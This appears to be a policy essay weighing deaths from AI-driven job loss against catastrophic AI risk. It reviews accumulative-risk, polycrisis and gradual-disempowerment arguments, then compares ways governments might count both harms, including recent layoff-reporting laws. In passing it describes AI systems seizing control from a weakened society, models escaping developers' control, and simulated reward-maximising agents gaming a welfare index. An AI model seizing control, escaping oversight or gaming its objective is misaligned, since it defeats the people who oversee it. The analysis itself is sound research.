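The argument from permanent loss gives almost no extra weight to a disaster that kills 50 people, roughly the threshold in California's SB 53, and little more to one that kills a million. A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and roughly that many die every six days. Bostrom notes that even the world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population. Disasters of this size matter because of the people they kill and injure, just as diffuse harms do.

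Disasters would matter more if they made extinction more likely. On Bostrom's figures, a disaster that raised the probability of extinction by one in a million would cause an expected loss of 10 billion lives, however few people it killed directly. The same is true of a slow harm. Bostrom suggests that even if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should care more about whether mass unemployment raises the risk of an irreversible catastrophe than about how many workers it kills.

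### Permanent losses need not be sudden

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe doesn't require "a single decisive event", although Ord described it as one. Greaves includes the possibility that extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, which would take decades or centuries. A slow process could still have a decisive moment, after which nobody could reverse it, but people might pass that point without noticing.

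Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual *decisive* picture, in which a superintelligent AI system suddenly causes disaster, with an *accumulative* one. *Accumulative risk* builds up in four steps:

1. Many AI systems cause separate, limited disruptions.
2. The disruptions spread between connected systems, such as the economy, politics and the military.
3. They reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself.
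4. A further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political and corporate resistance has prevented a meaningful universal basic income. Disinformation has ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. Governments are too weak and divided to cooperate.

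The first three steps are plausible, and financial crises have followed a similar course. The fourth is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the world has largely recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that a crisis can spread quickly than that one can become permanent. Bostrom, who takes permanent collapse seriously, thought that survivors would probably rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone predicting a permanent collapse needs to explain why survivors would not rebuild.

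The trigger, a cyberattack, is also a discrete catastrophe. Without it, the weakened society might have had time to recover. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk of AI cyberattacks. Job displacement would matter in this scenario mainly because it made the attack harder to survive.

### Polycrisis

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, interactions between them will make their combined effect much worse than the sum of the individual harms, and the result will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

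For the second claim, Bales looks for ways one harm could make society worse at handling the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust governments and hospitals, as COVID-19 did at its peaks in Britain. Rich people could buy protection from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong.

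Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe: a small group could gain extreme and lasting power, competition could lead institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems, or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems from seizing control. The third route ends in the kind of takeover that AI safety researchers already worry about.

Bales calls all three routes speculative, and the final claim is where the model is most uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI causes several serious harms, a 50% chance that they interact badly if so, and then a 2% chance of existential catastrophe:

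0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.9%.

Raising the first two figures to 100% would only about double the answer, but well-informed people could easily disagree about the third by a factor of ten. Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, and mentions in passing that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. A realistic estimate would have to include such benefits.

### Gradual disempowerment

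The third account, from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that people could lose control of their societies without a collapse, even while the economy was booming. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems became cheaper and better than people in these roles, competition would push institutions to replace people, and institutions that refused would fall behind.

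Strikes would then lose their force, and governments would have less reason to respond to voters. Each loss could also make the others worse. For example, companies enriched by AI could lobby for looser rules, and culture produced by AI systems could make handing over control seem natural. People might become unable to influence any major decision. In the extreme case, they might be unable to afford food, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from displaced workers to people who cannot meet their basic needs.

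Kulveit and colleagues support the link between dependence and accountability by citing states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

Government payments to people who lost their jobs might not solve the problem. People living on state benefits would depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have to rely even more on political institutions that were themselves under pressure.

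The weakest step in the argument is from most people losing influence to everyone losing it for good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, points out that if AI systems did all the work, the income would go to their human owners, and governments could tax it. The heads of leading companies and countries would also have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI systems would warn them of the danger in time. On this view, extreme power for a few people is the more likely result, unless the AI systems are working against human interests. The essay guesses that such concentration, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI systems that do what their developers want.

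But formal ownership does not always bring real control. Britain, for example, collects taxes in the name of a king who does not decide how to spend them. Even if the objection holds, permanent rule by a small group of owners could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. The essay's argument therefore changes who would hold power more than how bad the outcome would be for everyone else.

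### Would mass unemployment weaken institutions?

In all three accounts, job displacement helps make society less able to deal with other dangers. The EA Forum essay on mass unemployment made the same claim. If it is right, even job loss that killed relatively few workers could increase the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Bales offers the most detailed mechanism, drawing on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality rises, more people compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a population that feels left behind. The conflict makes it harder to govern. A government occupied with riots and emergency benefits would have less time and money for inspecting AI laboratories or preparing for a pandemic.

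Bales argues from history and theory, and does not measure how much a given rise in unemployment would weaken a government. Mass unemployment during the Great Depression helped to destroy German democracy, but in the United States it led to new institutions, including a national system of unemployment insurance. Governments in the 1930s also had to cope with falling output. If AI made a country richer while eliminating jobs, the government could have more money to spend, provided it managed to tax the gains.

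Unemployment could even make AI safer by creating demand for regulation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike over the use of AI. A large movement of displaced workers might demand limits on AI development that safety researchers had failed to obtain on their own.

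Suppose mass unemployment raised the probability of extinction from 1% to 1.1%. Counting only people alive today, the expected toll would be:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million deaths.

For comparison, the estimate based on individual workers was about 410,000 American deaths if unemployment stayed 16 points higher for ten years. If public anger instead led to better safeguards and cut the probability of extinction to 0.9%, the same calculation would give 8 million fewer expected deaths. The effect on institutions could therefore matter more than the direct deaths, but nobody has shown whether it would make extinction more or less likely.

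### The case against slow catastrophes

Critics doubt that these chains would run to the end. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them and resist, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812 and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. A loss of control in one place also need not become global. The European Union, for example, might absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger protections for workers.

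The critics' point about resistance is convincing and makes these accounts less certain, but resistance does not make the future safe. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest could become less effective if governments used AI for surveillance and policing. Jedlička does not predict a calm recovery, and suggests that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

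*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow danger gives people time to respond. They could study gradual changes as they happened and use AI to help correct them, whereas an AI takeover might not become obvious until it was too late. That is a good reason to spend more of today's effort on sudden dangers. But as with asbestos, people might notice a slow harm too late to prevent much of it.

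Critics also complain that these theories turn ordinary social problems into existential ones. If every layoff or false news story could contribute to the end of civilisation, calling a risk "existential" would no longer help anyone set priorities. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications but does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so almost any setback could count as support for the theory.

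Greaves's example of helping a stranger cross the road suggests a sensible limit on what counts as a catastrophe. The help might eventually cause one, but it would be odd to call the help itself a catastrophe. Likewise, a layoff doesn't become a catastrophe because it contributes to a collapse. The laid-off worker's death matters whether or not civilisation survives, and any increase in existential risk is an additional harm that needs its own evidence.

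Low probability is not enough reason to ignore a slow catastrophe. Someone who thinks a 0.1% chance of sudden extinction deserves priority because so many future lives are at stake should give the same priority to a 0.1% chance of a slow but permanent loss of similar size. Better evidence for one probability, or a way to reduce one risk with fewer resources, could justify treating them differently.

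### Telling permanent harm from recoverable harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic means of getting it back. People already delegate many decisions, but this doesn't meet the second condition because they can change the rules or take back the authority.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that mostly address the first condition, such as the share of national income that goes to AI systems and the proportion of major corporate decisions those systems make. A rise in either would not show that the change was permanent. Evidence that individuals rely heavily on chatbots would not show this either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes that kind of disempowerment, which arises in particular uses of AI, from the more lasting and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

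Evidence about the second condition would have to come from attempts to recover or reverse course.

| What to observe | Suggests the harm is recoverable | Suggests it may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shocks | Jobs, services and public trust return to earlier levels | Each recovery takes longer or stops at a lower level |
| Attempts to withdraw AI | Staff can take over the work again | The necessary skills or equipment no longer exist |
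| Elections and laws | Voters can change leaders and tax income from AI | Votes continue but no longer affect major decisions |
| Differences between countries | Some countries keep or regain control | Every major country loses control in the same way |

These observations could change the estimated probability that a loss was permanent, but they wouldn't prove it, since a recovery might come a century later. If several governments tried to take back decisions from AI systems and all failed, the case for gradual disempowerment would be much stronger than it is now.

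By these standards, the known effects of job loss on mortality look recoverable for society, though not for the people who die. In Denmark, the increase in death rates shrank over time, and the country's institutions kept working. But those workers lost their jobs in an economy that still needed human labour. If AI removed that need, the Danish results would be little help in predicting whether displaced workers could regain their income or political influence.

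Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A tax office or hospital could occasionally do part of its work without AI for a day. Managers would then learn whether staff could still take over from the AI, while there was still time to retrain them if they couldn't.

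## Ways to count both kinds of harm

A government that wants to count deaths from AI-driven job loss alongside possible catastrophes could do so in at least four ways. It could put both on one scale, such as expected deaths. It could count them separately, with a threshold for each. It could add up harm over time and act once the total reaches a set level. Or it could leave catastrophes to AI developers and diffuse harm to labour, health and tax policy.

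To compare these designs, suppose that AI-driven job loss causes 2,000 excess deaths a year in the United States, and that AI also creates a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill 2 million Americans:

0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year.

The two risks are equal in expected deaths but require different evidence and remedies. Counting them in separate accounts works best here, provided someone has a duty to act on each account. A common scale is more useful for choosing between remedies than for deciding which harm is worse.

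### Should AI safety cover job loss?

Most AI safety researchers study misuse or existential risk. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that this focus is too narrow, and that the greatest immediate risk may be damage to people's agency and economic dignity at work. It gives two reasons not to limit AI safety to catastrophes: falling prosperity and rising inequality could build up to a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, and people's estimates of distant catastrophes may be biased or poorly founded.

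The point about weak estimates is fair, but forecasts of AI unemployment are not much stronger. Hazra and colleagues do not estimate how many people job loss would harm, so their paper is a better argument for including job loss than for putting it first.

Most of their remedies would require government action. They call for broader unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for people whose work trains AI models. They doubt that slowing AI development would work, because it might move elsewhere. They ask AI researchers to anticipate job losses and build safeguards into systems that automate work, but do not specify the safeguards.

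*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smaller extension of AI safety. Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. The paper proposes adding psychological harm, such as the distress of a user whom a chatbot tells to die. It shows how engineers could analyse this harm with a *bow-tie diagram*, which has causes on the left, an unwanted event in the middle, consequences on the right, and controls in between.

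Fearnley and colleagues would leave out *systemic* harms, which affect whole communities or institutions and which they consider intractable for current safety methods. These harms are indirect, take years to develop and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Job displacement, for example, can result from separate decisions by thousands of employers, which leaves no single event to put in the middle of the diagram.

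This is a good reason not to give the problem to safety engineers, but the deaths should still be counted. A fatal stroke after a layoff is a physical harm, and epidemiologists have methods for estimating how many such deaths occur.

A broader scope could also draw attention away from the most severe risks, but only if the same people had to work on the added harms. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to retrain workers who were laid off. If an AI company moved five of its 20 safety researchers to forecasting unemployment, it would have five fewer people to test whether its models could help someone make a virus. A government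 could avoid this by hiring labour economists to do the forecasting.

A narrow scope may leave nobody responsible for some harms. Developers can say that employment is a matter for governments, while labour agencies can say that deaths are a matter for health officials. Fearnley and Habli do not take sides on how broadly to define safety, but they warn that a very narrow definition could miss many of AI's real effects. They also class existential risk as a recent addition to the traditional idea of safety. Anyone who excludes job loss on the grounds of tradition would therefore have to exclude an AI takeover too.

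### How other fields limit deaths without naming victims

Air quality regulators can limit pollution without proving that it caused any particular person's heart attack. The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 2024, EPA lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. If an area's three-year average exceeds the limit, the state must produce a plan to clean up the air.

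OSHA takes a similar approach to workplace hazards. Its limit for asbestos is 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, averaged over eight hours. When OSHA set that limit in 1994, it estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at that level would still cause about 3.4 extra cancers per 1,000 workers. It accepted the remaining risk because a lower limit did not seem feasible.

The lead opinion in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 risk of death significant, but not a risk of 1 in a billion. After the Danish plant closures, there were about 11 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men over 20 years. OSHA's exposure limits do not cover job loss, but regulators would take a risk this large seriously if it came from a chemical.

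Drug regulators also look for harms that were too rare to detect before approval. American manufacturers must report serious, unexpected adverse events within 15 days of learning about them, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. Analysts then look for patterns, which further studies can test.

A trial can reveal a statistical harm without identifying its victims. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year per 100 people taking it, compared with 0.8 per 100 on a placebo. About half of the events in the Vioxx group would probably have happened anyway, and nobody could tell which.

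All three systems rely on a measurable exposure, such as particles, fibres or doses. The closest equivalent for job displacement is a layoff caused by AI, but employers have a lot of freedom in how they explain layoffs.

### One common scale

The choice of unit can determine whether the two harms count as equal. If each worker who died lost 25 years of life and each victim of the disaster lost 40, the annual losses would be 50,000 life-years for the workers and 80,000 for the disaster victims. At $14.1 million per death, each harm would cost $28.2 billion a year, although that value was never meant for a disaster of this size.

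Uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose half of the experts put the annual chance of the disaster at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. Their figures imply 200 and 20,000 expected deaths, and the ordinary average is:

(200 + 20,000) ÷ 2 = 10,100.

The disaster now looks five times as bad as job loss, almost entirely because of the more pessimistic experts' estimates. A geometric average, which treats each factor of ten equally, gives a probability of 0.1% and makes the two harms equal again. The choice of average therefore affects the comparison more than most plausible disagreements about how many people die after layoffs.

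A common scale works better for comparing remedies. In the earlier example, extending laid-off workers' health insurance cost $10 million for each death prevented. Suppose the disaster is an engineered pandemic, and screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost $500 million a year and cut the risk by a tenth. Screening would then prevent 200 expected deaths a year, at $2.5 million each. Both policies would be worth their cost, but screening would prevent more deaths per dollar. If screening cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would cost $25 million per death prevented, more than the health insurance.

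This design needs death records linked to layoffs, forecasts of catastrophe and estimates of how well each remedy works. A finance ministry or central budget office would have to apply it, because few other bodies can move money between pandemic prevention and health insurance. The easiest way to game it would be to choose convenient inputs. An AI company could cite the lowest probability of disaster and subtract every life its medical software saved, while an agency that wanted a larger budget could cite the highest. It might take decades to show that either was wrong.

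### Two separate accounts

A government could instead count possible disasters and excess deaths separately, with a limit for each. Suppose it had to act if the chance of an AI disaster that killed at least a million people exceeded 0.01% a year, or if AI-driven job loss killed more than 1,000 people a year. In the example, the chance of disaster is ten times its limit and the deaths from job loss are twice theirs. The government would have to act on both without first deciding which was worse, and a new forecast of the disaster would not change what it had to do about job loss.

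The thresholds still imply an exchange rate. A disaster exactly at the limit would amount to:

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

Since the limit for job loss is 1,000 deaths, the government would treat an expected death in a disaster as ten times as important as one from job loss. The risk of social collapse might justify that ratio, but the government should state it and explain it.

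The disaster account could draw on developers' risk assessments, which an AI regulator would check. The job-loss account would need linked employment and death records, and labour and health agencies to act on them. It would also need a threshold that does not yet exist. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) surveyed 32 AI governance frameworks and found none with an enforceable numerical limit on social and economic harm.

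Developers could game this design by how they classify deaths. If AI errors in hospitals killed several hundred people over a year, a company might argue that the deaths were neither a disaster nor an effect of job loss, and so belonged in neither account. A rule that every AI-related death must go into one account or the other would prevent this. Officials might also be tempted to adjust their methods if an estimate came out at 1,050 deaths.

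### Cumulative triggers

A cumulative trigger adds up harm over a period, or across many incidents, and sets off a response the government has agreed in advance. If the trigger were 5,000 deaths from job loss within five years, the deaths in the example would reach it after two and a half years.

This would do almost nothing about the disaster. Over five years, the chance that it would not happen is:

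0.999^5 ≈ 99.5%.

A count of catastrophes would probably stay at zero, and if it rose, the response would begin after 2 million people had died. A trigger for catastrophes would therefore have to count near misses, such as AI models that escaped their developers' control.

A trigger based on unemployment could also miss the deaths from job loss. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill that could extend benefits to 52 weeks, from the current standard of up to 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%. If losing work adds 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year, 2,000 added deaths in a year would imply about 1.3 million more people out of work. That is 0.8% of the labour force, enough to raise unemployment from 4.0% to about 4.8%, still below the 8.5% trigger.

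Counting the deaths directly would require better records, because American death certificates give a person's usual occupation but do not show whether the person had recently lost a job. Nobody would notice another 2,000 deaths in the national total. Among the 1.3 million displaced workers, however, deaths would rise from about 4,000 to 6,000, far more than chance could explain. Researchers could find this increase by linking layoff records to death records, though they would still need a comparison group, since workers who lose their jobs may already differ in health from those who keep them.

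Adding up reported AI incidents would still leave many diffuse harms uncounted. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, analysed cases from the AI Incident Database, which relies on journalism and had collected more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann points out that many harms never appear in the database because they do not happen as discrete events. The paper's framework also requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, so it would probably exclude all 2,000 deaths.

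The body that runs the response, such as a state unemployment office, would act automatically once the total reached the trigger. Employers could hold the count down by spreading out their layoffs or giving another reason for them. A government that wanted to save money could choose a statistic that rises slowly, such as the unemployment rate, which omits people who have stopped looking for work.

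### A division of labour

The last design is closest to current practice. Developers would assess and reduce the 0.1% chance of disaster, while governments would reduce the 2,000 deaths through benefits, health insurance and taxes. This gives each problem to the people with the most control over it, and there is some evidence that safety nets soften the effects of job loss.

But developers already have legal duties concerning catastrophes, whereas no US agency has a clear duty to estimate or reduce deaths after AI layoffs. Without such a duty, this design could amount to counting only catastrophes. Governments would also need developers and employers to tell them which jobs AI was replacing.

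Even if the government is responsible for dealing with job loss, AI companies can still be made to pay for it. Supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe a bill that would tax large technology companies to fund training and a stronger safety net. But companies could agree that job loss is the government's responsibility while lobbying against the taxes needed to address it. Hazra and colleagues warn of this kind of influence, which economists call regulatory capture.

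People could keep two accounts, one to measure each kind of harm, and still divide responsibility for reducing them.

| Design | Data needed | Who acts | Easiest way to game it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common scale | Deaths, probabilities, costs of remedies | Budget office | Choose a convenient probability | A tie, until the cost of remedies breaks it |
| Two accounts | Risk assessments and linked death records | AI regulator; labour and health agencies | Put a harm in neither account | Action on both |
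| Cumulative triggers | Running totals of deaths, job losses or incidents | Agency that runs the response | Split or relabel layoffs | Action on job loss only, if the records exist |
| Division of labour | Information shared between developers, employers and agencies | Developers and governments | Leave the cost to someone else | Action on the disaster, and on job loss if an agency has the duty |

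### Laws and bills on reporting AI layoffs

Under any of these designs, governments would need to know how many people lose their jobs to AI. A California Assembly analysis said policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how automation was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes.

California has since passed a law to collect some of that data. SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees. Employers at these workplaces must already give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. If AI or other automation causes the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must also include the number of jobs affected, the tasks involved and the type of technology, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter.

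The law gives employers considerable leeway. It does not define "substantial part", and a company could lay off 45 people every five weeks, or about 450 in a year, without reaching the threshold. The civil penalty for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day.

Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that one version covered layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Legislators replaced that duty with a single state study of hiring, due by January 1, 2028. The dropped reporting duty may be the most important omission, because slower hiring seems to explain most of the recent fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.

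Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, says the law takes effect in July 2027. The law's text gives no effective date, and California laws without one usually take effect the following January.

New York's experience suggests that a reporting rule may produce very little data. The state changed its layoff notices in 2025 to ask whether AI was involved, and Giella reports that in the following year no employer said it was. Companies nationwide publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January through November 2026. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut has required employers to address AI's role in their layoff notices since October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

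New York legislators have tried to go further. In June 2026, both houses passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). By early September, Governor Hochul had not signed it, and legislators were pressing her for a decision (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

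There is no equivalent federal law. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. According to MeriTalk, large companies and federal agencies would have to report every quarter on layoffs due to AI and on related hiring, retraining and unfilled positions. Reports on unfilled positions would cover some of what California left out. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

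None of these laws or bills requires anyone to count deaths. To count them, a health agency would still have to identify the displaced workers in payroll or unemployment records and follow them for years.

### Welfare indices

Some researchers would rather track a country's overall welfare than individual layoffs. Kandasamy's Human Utility Factor is an index that multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so high scores on two cannot easily offset a very low score on the third. Governments would control the index by adjusting the amount of automation, income redistribution and the share of people in work. Kandasamy suggests adding limits based on the index to the EU's AI Act, but the proposal has no legal force.

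A related index, which Kandasamy uses to measure prosperity, has a basic problem. It takes economic output per person after inflation, adjusts it for inequality, and then divides by consumer prices again. Suppose real output per person rises by 10%, inequality stays the same and prices rise by 30%:

1.10 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.85.

The index falls by 15%, even though the average person can buy more. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment because the two measures of inflation cover different goods. That could be a reason to replace one measure with the other, but not to apply both.

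Kandasamy also found that the Human Utility Factor can be gamed. In a simulation, AI agents trained to maximise their rewards settled on heavy automation with little redistribution, which satisfied the index but defeated its purpose. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. A limit on deaths among displaced workers would also need to be separate, because average welfare could rise while more of those workers died.
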